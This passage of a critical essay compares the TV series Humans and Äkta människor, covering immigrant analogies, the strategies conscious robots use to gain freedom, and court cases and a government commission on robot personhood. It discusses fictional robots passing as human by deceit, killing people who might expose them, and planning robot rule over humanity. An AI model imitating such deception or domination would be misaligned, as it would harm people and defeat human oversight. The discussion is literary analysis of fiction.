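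Reviewers made most of the other comparisons with immigrants. Den of Geek's reviewer saw the Hawkinses as quarrelling over synths instead of the EU and immigration, with Laura wanting fair treatment for newcomers and Joe wishing they had never arrived. The same reviewer thinks the turn to British politics brought *Humans* closer to *Äkta människor*, where anti-hubot violence and revenge for it had been central from the start. VODzilla.co's *First look UK TV review* described the show as a thriller about racial prejudice and the integration of immigrants, and Entertainment Voice's *The Machines Have Revolted as AMC’s ‘Humans’ Begins Its Third Season* described the synth underground as "worried refugees".

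The plot also includes refugees, and the character who wrongly turns them away is himself a synth. Mia and Niska rescue four synths who have nowhere to go. Max, who preaches forgiveness to humans, has too few supplies and refuses to let refugee synths live in the Railyard. Agnes, one of his critics there, later finds them dead.

### How far the fear is justified

The science fiction novelist Peter Watts (2015), in *“Humans”? They Weren’t Kidding*, thought the comparison had ruined the first series. He complained that nothing changes except that synths rather than Mexicans do the gardening, and people rail against robots rather than immigrants for taking their jobs. He would have preferred a question that arises only for machines, such as whether anyone could oppress a conscious robot built so that it truly wanted to work in a mine. Stories about immigrants can't help to answer that, because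 employers can't choose what immigrants want. Three years later *Wrong Questions*, which praises *Humans* much more than Watts does, expressed disappointment that the third series fell back on "shopworn tropes" about despised minorities.

Another problem with the comparison is that prejudice against immigrants depends largely on false beliefs, above all that they are dangerous as a group, while some of the corresponding beliefs about robots are true in these two series. Niska murders an elderly couple in the first episode of the Swedish series, and Bea wants hubots to replace humanity. Agnes blows herself up at a memorial for the dead of Day Zero. A viewer who took the comparison literally might conclude that nationalists are partly right about immigrants too, which the writers presumably did not intend.

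The belief that they take people's jobs is also truer of robots than of immigrants. Hubots did take Roger's job, and every other job on his floor. An immigrant who takes a job rents a flat, buys food and pays tax, which makes work for other people, while a hubot needs only electricity and the employer keeps the money a worker would have earned. Roger has a real grievance, and a party that demanded compensation for him, or a limit on hubots in warehouses, would deserve a hearing. The Real Humans movement wants a society without hubots. As long as hubots feel nothing, this is a policy on technology that people could reasonably support. At the launch, a journalist asked the cast whether a tech-free Waltringham would tempt them, and Goodman-Hill answered, "Now, more than ever." It is hard to imagine an actor saying this cheerfully about a town without immigrants. But applying the policy to conscious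 hubots would mean killing them or driving them out, and the movement does not distinguish them from hubots that feel nothing.

In the third series, politicians and commentators debate on television whether a terror cell among the green-eyed synths makes all of them dangerous. Campaigners for synth rights reply that nobody should blame all synths for what a few have done, and they are right even though the danger is real. The police had some reason to search the Railyard, because some people there sympathised with the bombers, and Max's adviser Anatole turns out to be their leader. Suspicion is enough to justify a search, but killing Flash needed a reason specific to Flash, and the gang had none. The bombers reason the same way as the gang when they attack a bar full of humans who get on with synths.

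One reply to the campaigners is that conscious synths all run the same code, so a fault found in one might be present in every other. A manufacturer would recall the whole line for such a fault. This argument is stronger for robots than it could be for immigrants, and if the code made synths murderous, it would be sensible to fear each of them. But Max and Agnes both have the code, and he spends the third series trying to stop her from hurting people. The colour test that children learn in school is also unreliable, since Stanley has orange eyes and receives an order to kill the Hawkinses. The code does give every conscious synth the ability to harm a human if it decides to, but the villagers of Waltringham have always lived among human neighbours with the same ability.

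## How conscious robots seek freedom

Conscious robots in both series want to live without owners, but they disagree about how to do so. Before the third series of *Humans*, Sam Vincent told AMC that the synths could act violently, negotiate, or withdraw and hope that humans would accept them in time. Many robots also try to pass as human, an option he didn't mention.

*Äkta människor* has too few conscious hubots for a settlement or a mass movement. Most of them hide among humans, kill humans, or do both. In the remake, settlements and mass movements become possible after Day Zero, when millions of synths become conscious.

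| Strategy | Who follows it | What they do | What it costs | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Florentine | Marries a human and brings up a baby | She takes the baby from a hotel room | Her husband dies, and a court has to decide her future |
| Passing | Karen | Brings up Sam as a human boy in a synth-free village | Constant pretence, for both of them | A mob kills her, and Sam escapes |
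| Passing and violence | Bea | Works as a detective while planning hubot rule | She kills people who could expose her | She is still hunting for the code in the last episode |
| Separation | Max | Runs the Railyard | He turns away refugees, who die | The government and a mob attack the settlement |
| Violence | The Swedish Niska | Kills witnesses and enemies | The police hunt the whole group | Bea shoots her |
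| Violence | Hester | Tortures and kills humans | She loses her allies | The British Niska kills her |
| Violence | Agnes and Anatole | Bomb a memorial and plan synth supremacy | The government gets its reason to attack | Agnes dies in the blast, and Max kills Anatole |
| Public appeal | Mia | Lives openly among humans and asks for a say in government | Abuse, arrest and finally her life | A mob kills her on camera, and a vigil follows |

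### Passing

Bea is a robot version of Leo's dead mother, much as Karen is in the remake. As a detective, she investigates the murders Niska committed. When she finds Niska in the pastor's attic, she says nothing to her partner, Ove. The two hubots keep in touch through an internet dating site. For Ove's birthday, Bea gives him a robot-shaped memory stick containing a copy of Eischer's code.

Anyone who knows that Bea is a hubot is a danger to her. In the second season, she goes to Ove's home to get the memory stick back, and when his wife recognises her, Bea kills the wife and the son. According to Theme Ontology's *Real Humans collection*, Bea tells Roger that she joined the anti-hubot movement because she wanted to be human. She lies to Roger about many other things, so her explanation is weak evidence of what she wants.

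Flash, who becomes Florentine, is more sincere about it. She leaves the fugitives after a series of quarrels and sets out to find a human husband. She marries Douglas Jarméus, whose father, Claes, owns Inger's law firm. The couple want to adopt but learn that they must wait three years, and Florentine brings home a baby she has taken from a hotel room. By the next episode, Douglas is dead and she is raising the child, Maryanne. According to Theme Ontology, Claes defends her when others try to disinherit her and take Maryanne away, and the dispute goes to court.

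Florentine's wish for a family is ordinary, but it leads her to seriously harm another family. A human widow can inherit from her husband, and it is hard to see why a conscious hubot should not have the same right. But being conscious doesn't entitle her to somebody else's baby, and a human who did what she did would probably lose the child.

Mimi takes a different approach in the same season. She takes a job at the law firm, openly as a hubot, and wants the same rights as her human colleagues. Some of the staff don't like it.

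In the remake, Karen has been passing as human for years before she has to teach Sam to do it. In AMC's *(SPOILERS) HUMANS Q&A*, Ruth Bradley, who plays her, said that a synth has to save its battery, which makes it hard to look relaxed the way humans do. Karen therefore often keeps her hands in her pockets in the first series. She tells Sam that humans move so much because they can't hide their emotions. Karen and Sam have to imitate these movements while hiding their real feelings, including their grief for Pete.

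Karen is better at imitating a mother's manner than at protecting a child. In the third episode of the last series, a car seems about to hit Sam, and her programming stops her from even trying to save him. In the fourth episode, the people of Waltringham have almost discovered that Sam is a synth when Karen holds up her bleeding hand to show them that she is one. They kill her while Sam gets away.

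The creators have since clarified that Karen overrode her programming rather than finding a loophole in it. In AMC's *Why Karen's Painful Sacrifice Is a "Victory"*, Brackley attributes this to "sheer force of will" and calls her death a victory "for the human within her". Bradley attributes it to love. Neither explains how a feeling can override code. Brackley's praise is also a little odd, because it implies that Karen's courage was human rather than her own. In the finale, Sam, who is also a synth, tries to give himself up to another mob in the same way.

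### Max and the Railyard

The Railyard begins as an abandoned train where Max and Flash shelter during the second series. A year after Day Zero, its residents are making art, reading and finding out what they like. Brackley told AMC that he wanted to show them working out an identity and a culture of their own. They could hardly do this if they hid among humans, as Karen does.

But Max doesn't control the fence or the electricity supply. When power runs short, he disconnects Leo's life support to save a dying synth, hoping Leo will survive without it, and Leo does. When armed police raid the settlement, Agnes and another resident, Ferdinand, stand up to the commander. Max overpowers Agnes before the police can open fire. He then makes Leo and Mattie leave for their own safety.

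Max refuses to take in refugees because of the same shortages. He has a duty to the residents who already depend on him, and sharing their power with newcomers might kill some of those residents. But the refugees die, and Max, who had already risked one life to save another, could have known what might happen to them. Their deaths make Agnes even angrier with him. After she tries to assassinate members of the Dryden Commission during a visit, he locks her in a shipping container, which is an especially cruel punishment because she woke up inside a locked chest.

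Max hates violence and believes that good behaviour will eventually win humans over, but running the Railyard leads him to guard a border and keep a prisoner. Vincent told AMC that he and Brackley gave Ivanno Jeremiah, who plays Max, the phrase "Heavy is the head that wears the crown" early on.

When the Commission introduces a £300 fine for damaging a conscious synth, Max is delighted and opens the gates. The fine is small for what may be a killing, and it doesn't last long enough to change much. By the finale, Max is trying to get his people to Norway, but before they can leave, the government tries to destroy them through the chargers that have kept them alive for a year. Mia arrives in time to unplug most of them, but then the mob arrives. According to Den of Geek, Max had planned passive resistance, but Sam spoils it by starting the fight.

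### Who gets sympathy for violence

The Swedish Niska kills for practical reasons. In the first episode, an old man hits a hubot with his car, panics and drives home, and the fugitives follow him and capture him and his wife. Leo tells the group to hide in a church, but once the others have set off, Niska goes back and murders the couple so that they can't talk. She later kills a police dog that is tracking the group. She shows some sense of how to treat people when she makes Flash apologise for insulting the pastor's wife, Eva, but she soon threatens to kill Eva herself.

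Niska's death does not slow Bea's plan for hubot rule. Gordon, the hubot who read the Bible until a congregation threw him out, eventually helps her. As Bea tries to reach the robot brain in David Eischer's exhumed body, he says, "We will never die. We are going to rule."

The remake usually shows how humans treated a robot before it shows the robot turning violent. The British Niska serves clients at a brothel before she kills one. Hester, an industrial synth, sees Ten die as he helps rescue her from the people hunting conscious synths. She tortures one of the hunters for information, and when Max secretly lets the man go, she chases him and drowns him in a puddle. She later kills the woman who shot Ten, as well as Pete and a Qualia worker she has taken hostage.

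Hester's last hostage is Laura. The best part of the second series' finale, according to Frame Rated, is their argument about whether to change people's minds peacefully or by force. Leo then tries to reason with Hester, and this peaceful persuasion works until she realises he is lying to her and stabs him.

Agnes gets the most sympathy. The writers show her waking in the chest two episodes before she takes a bomb to a memorial for the dead of Day Zero. Den of Geek's *Humans series 3 episode 6 review* describes her pleading with a woman who has just abused her to run for her life. According to the review, the episode is an attempt to understand Agnes without excusing her. SpoilerTV's *Humans - Episode 3.06 - Review* (2018) gives the reaction of a viewer who had hated Agnes for weeks but was still a little sad when she pressed the trigger.

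The remake is more sympathetic to its robots because it shows more of how they came to do harm, not because they do less of it; Hester kills at least four people. This may lead viewers to expect an excuse, as if a conscious robot could be cruel only because a human had been cruel first. *Äkta människor* is harsher, but it also allows for robots that choose for themselves to do wrong, as we should expect if robots are people.

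The bombing is a disaster for the synths. The members of the Dryden Commission see the smoke and start Basswood. Mia, who was due to speak to them at that hour, is caught up in the panic, and the police arrest her.

### Anatole's religion

Max thinks of Anatole as a loyal adviser, but Anatole sends Agnes to the memorial. Ukweli Roach, who plays him, told AMC that Anatole has been conscious for less than a year and needs his existence to have meaning. He treats David Elster as a god and believes that Elster intended Day Zero. He thinks synths are the superior race and wants them to live apart from humans and eventually dominate them.

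Viewers know that Mattie released the code to save Mia, and that Elster had been dead for years. Den of Geek's *Humans series 3 episode 7 review* calls this kind of faith "desperate fiction". But Anatole's mistake is understandable because, according to Roach, Max never told him that some synths were conscious before Day Zero. As Vincent pointed out, many humans believe in a creator they can't observe. Anatole really did have one, though he draws the wrong conclusions from that.

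### Anatole's test of Laura

Stanley, the Hawkinses' orange-eyed helper, is a conscious robot who wears stolen eyes and also works for Anatole. While Agnes is at the memorial, he is supposed to murder the members of the Dryden Commission, but he has come to like Laura and can't go through with it. Anatole therefore goes to the Hawkins house with several followers and an old man they have taken off the street.

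Anatole tells Laura that she must choose whether Sam or an old man dies, and that both will die if she refuses. Sam has lived with her family since Karen's death and has just promised to protect her, while the old man is a stranger. Laura names Sam as the one to die. Anatole then reveals that he was bluffing and kills neither of them. Sam and Stanley leave with him, and Laura's family is appalled at her.

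When Laura has to choose between saving Sam, a synth child she knows, and a human stranger, she chooses the human. Anatole claims this exposes the hypocrisy of every human who professes to be a friend of synths. He thinks humans will always protect their own kind first, so synths can never be their equals. Den of Geek's reviewer accepts that the scene proves him right. The test is clever because people usually favour a child they know over an adult they don't, which gave Laura ordinary reasons to save Sam.

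Laura's answer is much weaker evidence than Anatole claims. Even if she had valued both lives equally, she would still have had to say one name, and about half the time it would have been Sam's. A single forced answer can't show whether she cared about both equally or preferred humans, let alone what all humans would do.

She may also have been trying to save both. Vincent suggested to AMC that Laura may have thought a group of synths would be much less likely to carry out the threat if she named the synth. He also mentioned the legal trouble that would follow if a human died in her house. In the end, he thought, she doesn't really choose Sam, and his is simply "the name that escapes her lips". It is impossible to know which explanation is true, and Laura, who is left in doubt, may not know either.

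Even if Laura did put the old man before Sam because he was human, in a choice that nobody should have to make, she could still sincerely support synth rights and mean everything she has said to the Commission. Equal rights don't depend on everybody loving everybody else equally. Most parents would save their own child before a stranger's, but they can still think it wrong to enslave or kill the stranger's child.

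Anatole doesn't hold himself to the same standard. He has just sent Agnes to her death, and he believes synths matter more than humans, so he can't object to partiality itself. Laura's only answer that might have passed his test was to condemn an innocent man. In AMC's *Why Anatole Is Set on Exposing the "Hypocrisy" of Humans*, Vincent calls this a demand for "ideological perfection", which only a fanatic can meet.

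Roach gives a simpler reason for the test. Anatole already expected Laura to choose the human, and came to the house because he was losing Stanley. Roach calls it "massive emotional manipulation". The manipulation works for about a day. Anatole takes over the Railyard and deactivates Max, then tries to kill Leo for speaking badly of Elster. Stanley turns against him and switches Max back on, and Max kills Anatole, despite being the most determined pacifist in the series. Vincent thinks Max had no other way to protect the synths, and he may be right.

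Even so, Sam's hurt is real. He is a child who heard a woman he trusted say that he should die, and arguments about what her answer proved would not comfort him much.

Kevin faces a similar choice in the last episode of *Äkta människor*. According to Theme Ontology's *Episode 10 story*, he must either run away and leave his girlfriend to hang or stay and be shot through the head with a nail gun. Roger rescues him before he decides, and Kevin spits in Roger's face.

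### How the British Niska changes

The British Niska at first sees humans much as Anatole does. Emily Berrington, who plays her, told AMC that Niska initially saw the world as binary, with humans on the bad side. In the first series, soon after escaping from the brothel, she meets a man in a bar and assumes he is about to cheat on his wife. She holds a knife ready behind her back until he mentions looking after his young daughter. Millican, the Hawkinses and her human lover Astrid later persuade her that people are more complicated than she thought.

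Niska meets Astrid in Berlin. In Channel 4's *Interview with Emily Berrington who plays Niska*, Berrington explains that synths avoid flying because of airport security and metal detectors, so Niska had to hide somewhere she could reach by rail. She uploads her copy of the consciousness code from Berlin. By the start of the third series, she is living with Astrid as a human and has mostly stopped fighting for other synths because she can't think what to do next.

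The bomb in the London bar injures Astrid, who asks Niska not to go after the bomber. Niska goes anyway. The bomber, Laurence, captures her, and she overpowers and kills him. Berrington thinks that revenge used to satisfy Niska and no longer does. Laurence's group believes in a saviour called the Synth Who Sleeps, and Niska sets out to find him. When her search puts her in danger, she shuts herself down and lets Paul, a man she has just met, take her the rest of the way. She wakes to find that the Synth Who Sleeps is V, in Odi's body. V gives her extraordinary knowledge and power.

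Den of Geek's reviewer thinks Niska was the right choice to receive the power, because giving it to gentle Mia would not have shown that synths can change. But Niska had already changed by then. Trusting Paul with her body is better evidence of that than anything V gives her, since she once refused even to switch off her pain around humans. She is also the only violent robot in either series who has time to change. Hester, who was conscious for only months, might have changed too, but Niska killed her.

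### Mia's appeal to the public

Mia feels partly responsible for Day Zero. In the third series she leaves the Railyard, on Niska's advice, and rents a flat in a human neighbourhood. Her neighbours are hostile, and a mob knocks her to the ground. Ed, who once tried to sell her, helps her up and later asks her to go with him to a remote Scottish island, but she refuses. According to AMC's *What Drives Mia to Risk Living Openly Among Humans*, Gemma Chan saw Mia as stoically determined to show that humans and synths can live side by side.

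Laura and the flat's previous tenant, a professor secretly sheltering a synth, encourage Mia to go further. She marches to Westminster and asks for a seat on the Dryden Commission, which agrees to hear her. Unlike Max, she wants to live among humans, and unlike Karen, she wants them to know she is a synth. Mia then loses her chance to speak because of Agnes's bomb, and she goes to prison until an official named Patel helps her escape.

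Mia reaches the Railyard as the last stage of Basswood begins. After she has unplugged most of the residents, supporters of We Are People break in and start killing them. She notices a television camera, walks into its view and repeats the word "Peace" while the men beat her to death. Show Snob (2018) describes the members of the Commission watching the broadcast and frantically trying to get the police to step in. Max and then Leo carry her body to the Commission's headquarters, and more and more people join them on the way.

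The Boar (2018) saw the story as a reminder of what non-violent action can achieve, although it found the repetition of the word "peace" heavy-handed. In AMC's *(SPOILERS) How Tragedy Finally Brings Synths and Humans Together*, Vincent says that Mia's sacrifice "has made possible" a future in which humans and synths live together. The series ends too soon to confirm this, as viewers see a large vigil but no new law or peace agreement.

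### The blameless victim

Mia's death invites the criticism that *Humans* makes rights depend on a perfect victim. She is patient and forgiving, she once saved a boy's life, and she doesn't fight back against the men who kill her. If it takes a victim like her to persuade people not to destroy synths, a synth like Agnes, who is bitter and frightened, has less protection. But a person doesn't have to be likeable to have a right to life. The story is also open to the objection that it puts the burden on synths, since humans do the killing and a synth has to die admirably before they stop.

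Den of Geek's *Humans series 3 episode 3 review* anticipated a similar ending with a different victim. It suggested that public harm to Sam might change people's minds, as the sight of Alan Kurdi, a drowned three-year-old refugee, did in Britain in 2015, but added that the effect there was temporary. This is a good reason not to make anyone's safety depend on pity, which also tends to go to children and other people who look harmless.

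Mia's martyrdom also fits the complaint about worn-out plots in Abigail Nussbaum's *Wrong Questions* essay, because martyrdom is one of the oldest scenes in stories about oppressed people.

The best reply is that Mia is trying to stop a massacre from a very weak position, not deciding who deserves rights. The government controls the electricity and the police, so the synths at the Railyard can't win a fight against it. Violence has just given the Commission its excuse to begin Basswood. Since Mia can't force the people in power to stop, she picks the method most likely to persuade them. A viewer can think she chose well and still find it disgraceful that she had to make that choice.

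This reply defends Mia better than it defends the writers. They could have let the Commission hear her speak, but they decided that the synths' only way to freedom was to have their gentlest character killed. Vincent told AMC that they thought some resolution between synths and humans might need her to make "the ultimate sacrifice".

Still, the series doesn't suggest that innocence is enough. Den of Geek's *Humans series 3 episode 4 review* notes how often synths hold out a hand to humans in these episodes. Flash, who was as blameless as Mia, did it just before a gang beat her to death. Afterwards the police raided her home and the Commission voted to keep her friends locked up. Lord Dryden, who leads the Commission, also refused Max's outstretched hand at first, but took it once the cameras were flashing.

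## Courts, tests and commissions on what a robot is

In both series, the law treats a robot as property by default, and good behaviour doesn't let a conscious robot decide what people may lawfully do to it. In *Äkta människor*, characters test this rule in a suit against a nightclub and in a dispute over an inheritance and a child. In *Humans*, Niska asks to be tried for murder, and a government commission later has to decide the status of every conscious synth in Britain.

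### Property, welfare and personhood

The law can protect a robot as property, as a being that can suffer, or as a person. If a robot is only property, a stranger who smashes it owes the owner compensation, but an owner who smashes it owes nobody anything. Animal cruelty laws protect an animal for its own sake, even from its owner, but the animal still has an owner, and a human has to bring the case. A legal person holds rights in its own name. It can own things and go to court, and a court can hold it responsible for what it does.

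*Persons or Property?*, Carlsson's article in the Uppsala law yearbook *De Lege*, looks at how three novels about humanlike machines treat these questions. In all three, the robots are legal objects, which people own, rather than legal subjects, who hold rights. In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, the narrator, Charlie, pays £86,000 for a robot named Adam and later destroys him with a hammer. The computer scientist Alan Turing, still alive in the novel, accuses Charlie of trying to destroy a life, but in law Charlie has only broken his own property. When Adam breaks Charlie's wrist, it legally counts as Charlie hurting himself with a product, not as an assault.

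Carlsson then borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Therése Fridström Montoya. A legal person is anyone the law recognises as able to have rights, and every human is one from birth, regardless of ability. A legal actor can also use those rights, which takes practical, intellectual and moral competence: looking after oneself, understanding the consequences of one's actions, and acting of one's own free will. A small child is a legal person but not a legal actor. Adam is the reverse, because he pays Charlie's tax and reports a crime to the police but can't claim anything for himself. Most of the conscious robots in the two series are in the same position.

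Fridström Montoya's scheme covers only humans, but companies are also legal persons, even though they feel nothing. Dogs can suffer and are still property. A parliament could therefore protect synths from cruelty without making them legal persons. It could also grant them legal personhood even if it didn't believe that they feel anything.

### The nightclub suit

In the fourth episode of *Äkta människor*, "Semi-Human Rights", Therese and her friend Pilar take their hubots, Rick and Bo, to a nightclub, which refuses to let the hubots in. The women hire Inger Engman to sue, and her boss, Henning, lets her take the case.

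Theme Ontology describes the possible wrong as discrimination against Therese and Pilar. Rick and Bo are property, so they can't be plaintiffs. A club can normally tell a customer to leave a possession outside, so the women have an arguable case only because they regard these possessions as their partners. Wadbled (2022), in *Le fantasme robotique du couple idéal*, finds that the first season's love affairs with robots raise an anthropological question and a social one that can't be separated. The suit also raises both, since a court could hardly decide whether the club had insulted two couples without defining what a couple is.

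In the sixth episode, the women drop their suit against the club when they learn that its lawyers will insist on checking Rick and Bo for illegal modifications. Leo removed Rick's Asimov protocols only after the evening at the club, so Rick was still an ordinary hubot when the club turned him away. The inspection would have uncovered an offence unrelated to the original complaint.

Rick's consent to the inspection doesn't come up. A human partner could refuse to let strangers search his mind, but the lawyers would be examining Rick as an exhibit. Therese and Pilar may spare Rick and Bo something by giving up, but they are mainly protecting themselves. A win would have benefited hubot owners, but it would not have let Rick go to a club on his own.

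### Florentine's case

The second season ends with a court case about Florentine, a free hubot who has been living as a human wife and mother. According to Theme Ontology, the court has to decide whether she may inherit from her dead husband, Douglas, and have full custody of Maryanne, the baby she took from a hotel room. Petra, who wants to destroy Florentine, has gone to the police and to Real Humans. Douglas's father, Claes, defends Florentine with a team from his own firm that includes Inger. The case is bound to set a precedent on whether hubots have the same rights as humans.

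If the law counts Florentine as a thing, she was never married to Douglas and can't inherit an estate, though she could be part of one. Nobody can say that she tricked him into the wedding, because, as CNRS Le Journal notes, he found out what she was and still wanted to marry her. Even if she won recognition as a person, she could still have to give the baby back, since legal persons often lose custody cases.

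Some of the evidence has little to do with Florentine. A man named Conny tells the court in tears that a babysitter hubot broke his son's neck some years earlier, and Inger points out that there is no evidence the hubot did it. Even if it did, the death has no bearing on a widow's right to inherit, but it could matter for custody if the judges thought hubots in general were unsafe with children, so Inger is right to contest it. Another witness, Carl, is completely paralysed, relies on machines to move and speaks with a synthesised voice. He is a useful comparison with Florentine because no court would doubt that he is a person.

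Mimi, seriously ill with the virus, is the most important witness. While she is on the stand, her brother, Seong, unexpectedly appears in the courtroom. Shortly before, the Engmans had learned that she might be a copy of a Korean woman. The other hubots Eischer freed also seem to be near-copies of people he loved.

Most accounts of the finale stop before the verdict. According to Simkl's *Real Humans season 2 episode 10 Recap and FAQ*, the court grants certain hubots legal status and treats them as citizens, partly because of Mimi's testimony. This outcome is likely but not certain, because the recap is loose and leaves out what happens to the estate and the baby. It fits Hallqvist's study of the series, which also describes Mimi gaining recognition at the trial.

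If the recap is right, much depends on the word "certain". Mimi impresses the court because she turns out to have human origins, so the judges can recognise her without deciding anything about machines in general. A ruling on that basis would probably cover Florentine, but not Rick, who gained a will of his own through a black-market modification. It ought to cover the clone of Inger's father, Lennart, but the authorities took the clone away earlier in the season after finding him raving in the street.

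Carlsson finds the same problem in the other two novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a mother orders a robot double of her sick daughter. If the girl dies, the double is meant to receive the software of Klara, a robot who has learned to behave like the girl. In Jeanette Winterson's *Frankissstein*, a scientist plans to load a dead man's scanned brain into a small robot on wheels. Carlsson asks whether the exact copy should have more rights than the trained imitation, or whether both are only software representing somebody who once lived. The Swedish judges would presumably prefer the scan. But Mimi suffers from the virus whether or not she began as a woman in Korea, and a ruling based on what she can feel would protect more of the hubots who need it.

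The University of Sydney review compares the trial to the one in *To Kill a Mockingbird* and treats the court as the real defendant, because it has to find justice in a prejudiced country. There is clearly prejudice, as the group Real Humans is outraged that Florentine might receive any rights, and one of its young members suggests a hubot "holocaust". But Florentine did take a baby, while the defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird* is innocent. Even without prejudice, the judges would have reason to ask whether a hubot should have rights, since most hubots do seem to feel nothing.

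Hellstrand and colleagues describe the hubots with Lauren Berlant's phrase "incipient citizens", figures of a future citizen who seem both a promise and a threat to the nation. Citizenship would help Florentine but would not make her safe. Leo was born human and so already had every right the court could give her, yet an intelligence agency locked him up and threatened to kill him for the code. After his death, a government official got Inger to accept a cleaned-up account of his imprisonment.

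### Niska asks to stand trial

At the start of the second series of *Humans*, Niska arrives at the Hawkinses' house and tells Laura that she wants to stand trial for killing a client at the brothel. She wants the court to try her as an individual, with Laura as her lawyer. Laura hesitates but agrees after Niska turns herself in.

Niska has good reason to ask for a murder trial. When Odi injured a woman in a supermarket, the police ordered his owner to have him recycled. Nobody asked whether Odi had meant to do it, because the law treated the injury as a fault in a machine. At a trial, Niska could explain herself, and even if the court convicted her, it would be recognising that she had acted and could answer for it. Her request is also fair evidence of two abilities that Fridström Montoya expects of a legal actor, since Niska understands what she did and comes forward voluntarily.

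Niska has to be tested for consciousness before she can have a trial. Laura struggles to get any emotional response out of her. This is a serious problem for the defence, which can't inspect Niska's mind directly and needs the assessors to see some feeling.

Laura could cite the killing as evidence that Niska was conscious, since Niska refused an order and then attacked the man who gave it. But a synth without its safety rules might do the same and feel nothing. Simon, for example, wouldn't stop having sex with Jill when she wanted him to, and nobody had reason to think he was conscious.

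In the fourth episode, Laura brings in Astrid, Niska's lover from Berlin, and tells her that Niska is a synth. Astrid can describe how Niska behaved when nobody was assessing her. She fell in love with Niska without knowing she was a synth, so sympathy for synths or a wish to help the case can't explain her first impressions. Her evidence shows that Niska can live closely with someone and form an attachment, but not that Niska feels that attachment, because a good enough imitation could also have deceived Astrid.

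Then a synth threatens Laura to make her drop the case, and Odi deactivates it. Niska hears about the threat, rejects the government's judgement on her and escapes. She never gets the trial she asked for, and her legal position is no better than when she gave herself up. She had offered to accept a court's authority, but the government would not treat her as someone who could make that offer.

### How a test of behaviour can fail

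The legal study *Should android (robots) be given legal personality?* holds that the only rational basis for deciding is whether the machine has become self-aware. The officials who test Niska seem to apply this principle. It is reasonable, but it makes her rights depend on a fact that nobody else can observe.

A test of behaviour can miss a conscious mind. Niska is conscious, but she has a great deal of control over what she shows. In the brothel, she had to pass for an ordinary machine, and a visible feeling could have given her away. An assessor who sees the same blank face could easily conclude that she is not conscious. Laura's toothpick test of Anita had missed Mia in the same way.

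The same test can also lead assessors to see a mind where there is none. Even if Niska had wept at the right moment, they would have had little more evidence, since a synth's adult functions can simulate passion on request. The roboticist Raja Chatila's warning about a robot programmed to say "ouch" applies here. An accused person also has every reason to put on a show of feeling, and a test that rewards displays of emotion will favour whoever performs best. Niska's refusal to perform may be a sign of honesty, but it counts against her in such a test.

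Wrongly deciding that a synth isn't conscious is a worse mistake than wrongly deciding that it is. If the assessors make the second mistake about an ordinary synth, its owner loses a useful machine, but if they make the first about Niska, they may allow somebody to destroy a person. This is a good argument for giving doubtful cases some protection, at least against cruelty and destruction, though it doesn't follow that every doubtful machine should be able to marry or vote.

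The assessors might do better to look for Elster's program in Niska's software, but she can hardly give the government a program that Hobb and Qualia have been hunting for. The search would also miss V, who is conscious without the program.

The test requires Niska to prove a capacity that the law presumes in everyone else in the room. A human defendant who shows no expression during his trial may make a bad impression on the jury, but he is still a person, and by Fridström Montoya's account he needed no abilities to become one.

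### The Dryden Commission

After Day Zero the government can no longer deal with conscious synths one at a time, so it sets up the Dryden Commission to decide what should happen to all of them. Lord Dryden leads the panel, which has no synth members. Its members include Neil Sommer, the scientist who lost his baby on Day Zero, and Laura, who has been campaigning for synth rights.

Laura's role is to speak for synths who could speak for themselves. Max, for example, governs a settlement of more than five hundred synths and is fully able to explain its needs, but the law gives him no standing to do so. By contrast, people with intellectual disabilities under Fridström Montoya's scheme already have rights but sometimes need help to use them.

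The other members vote to keep the synths confined. Laura considers resigning, then decides to stay and work for slower change. She thinks her colleagues may become more sympathetic if they spend time with synths, so she arranges a visit to the Railyard. Agnes tries to assassinate the visitors, but Anatole stops her, and the visit otherwise goes well.

Laura is probably right that people change their minds by getting to know synths, as Joe did with Karen and Sam. But the state shouldn't decide whether to lock somebody up by how likeable they are. The confinement also fits badly with every legal status the synths could have. Officials can store property, but accusing the synths of terrorism treats them as more than property. If the synths are legally persons, a court has to show what they did before imprisoning them. The Commission treats them as responsible enough to be dangerous but gives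 them none of the protection that goes with responsibility.

In the next episode, anyone who damages a conscious synth becomes liable to a £300 fine. Carlsson notes that a housekeeper in *Klara and the Sun* tells Klara to put on her seat belt or she will get "damaged", a word used for property, rather than "hurt", the word used for people. An offence of damaging a synth sounds like property law, but the residents of the Railyard no longer have owners to compensate, so the fine has to exist for the sake of the synths or for public order. This makes it most like the laws against cruelty to animals, though the penalty is low even compared with those.

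Max may have less protection than an ordinary synth has as property. A stranger who destroys Max owes £300. Jill and Pete had to pay a deposit on Simon, an ordinary synth, and a stranger who destroyed him would presumably owe them the price of a new one.

Mia asks for much more when she requests a seat on the Commission. She wants to help make the rules, not just hold rights under rules that others have made. The Commission agrees only to hear her, and Agnes's bomb prevents the hearing. The hearing would still have been a real advance, since the panel would have listened for the first time to a synth as someone with a view on her own future.

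### Basswood

Laura learns of a secret protocol called Basswood soon after she joins the Commission. She uses Sommer's attraction to her to try to find out what it is, but he refuses to tell her until the seventh episode, when it emerges that he and Dryden devised the plan. They already had it when the panel voted on confinement, toured the Railyard and introduced the fine.

The core of the plan is to disable most of the synths with power surges through the charging systems, after which the government will let anti-synth groups attack and kill the rest. The final episode opens with Basswood entering its third stage.

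After Day Zero, the government had reason to prepare for another emergency, and a plan to disable synths who were attacking people could be justified, but Basswood doesn't distinguish the bombers from other synths. In the second part of the plan, the government could send the police to finish the killing but chooses to leave it to a mob, which would let ministers describe a massacre as a riot. At the Commission's rate, anyone who destroyed all five hundred residents of the Railyard would owe about £150,000.

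Meanwhile, the authorities use ordinary legal procedure to look for the human who caused Day Zero. The American authorities arrest someone for releasing the code, and Mattie, who actually released it, sends an anonymous message to clear the suspect. The case depends on who acted and what the evidence shows. The synths of the Railyard, who did nothing that day except wake up, don't get this kind of inquiry.

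Neha Patel, the official who helped Mia escape from prison, tries to smuggle out a recording of Dryden for Laura to leak, and the police arrest her. Laura says live on the BBC that a genocide is taking place. By using that word, she treats the synths as a people, although British law does not. The police then arrest Laura and Sommer.

### Mousoutzanis on state power over bodies

Critics usually read artificial people as uncanny doubles, as copies without an original, or as stand-ins for a despised group. In *The Biopolitics of the Android*, an article on *Humans* in the journal *Foundation*, Mousoutzanis (2020) proposes another reading, based on Michel Foucault's idea of biopower. Foucault argued that modern states came to rule less through violence and the fear of death and more through monitoring and managing the health and lives of their populations.

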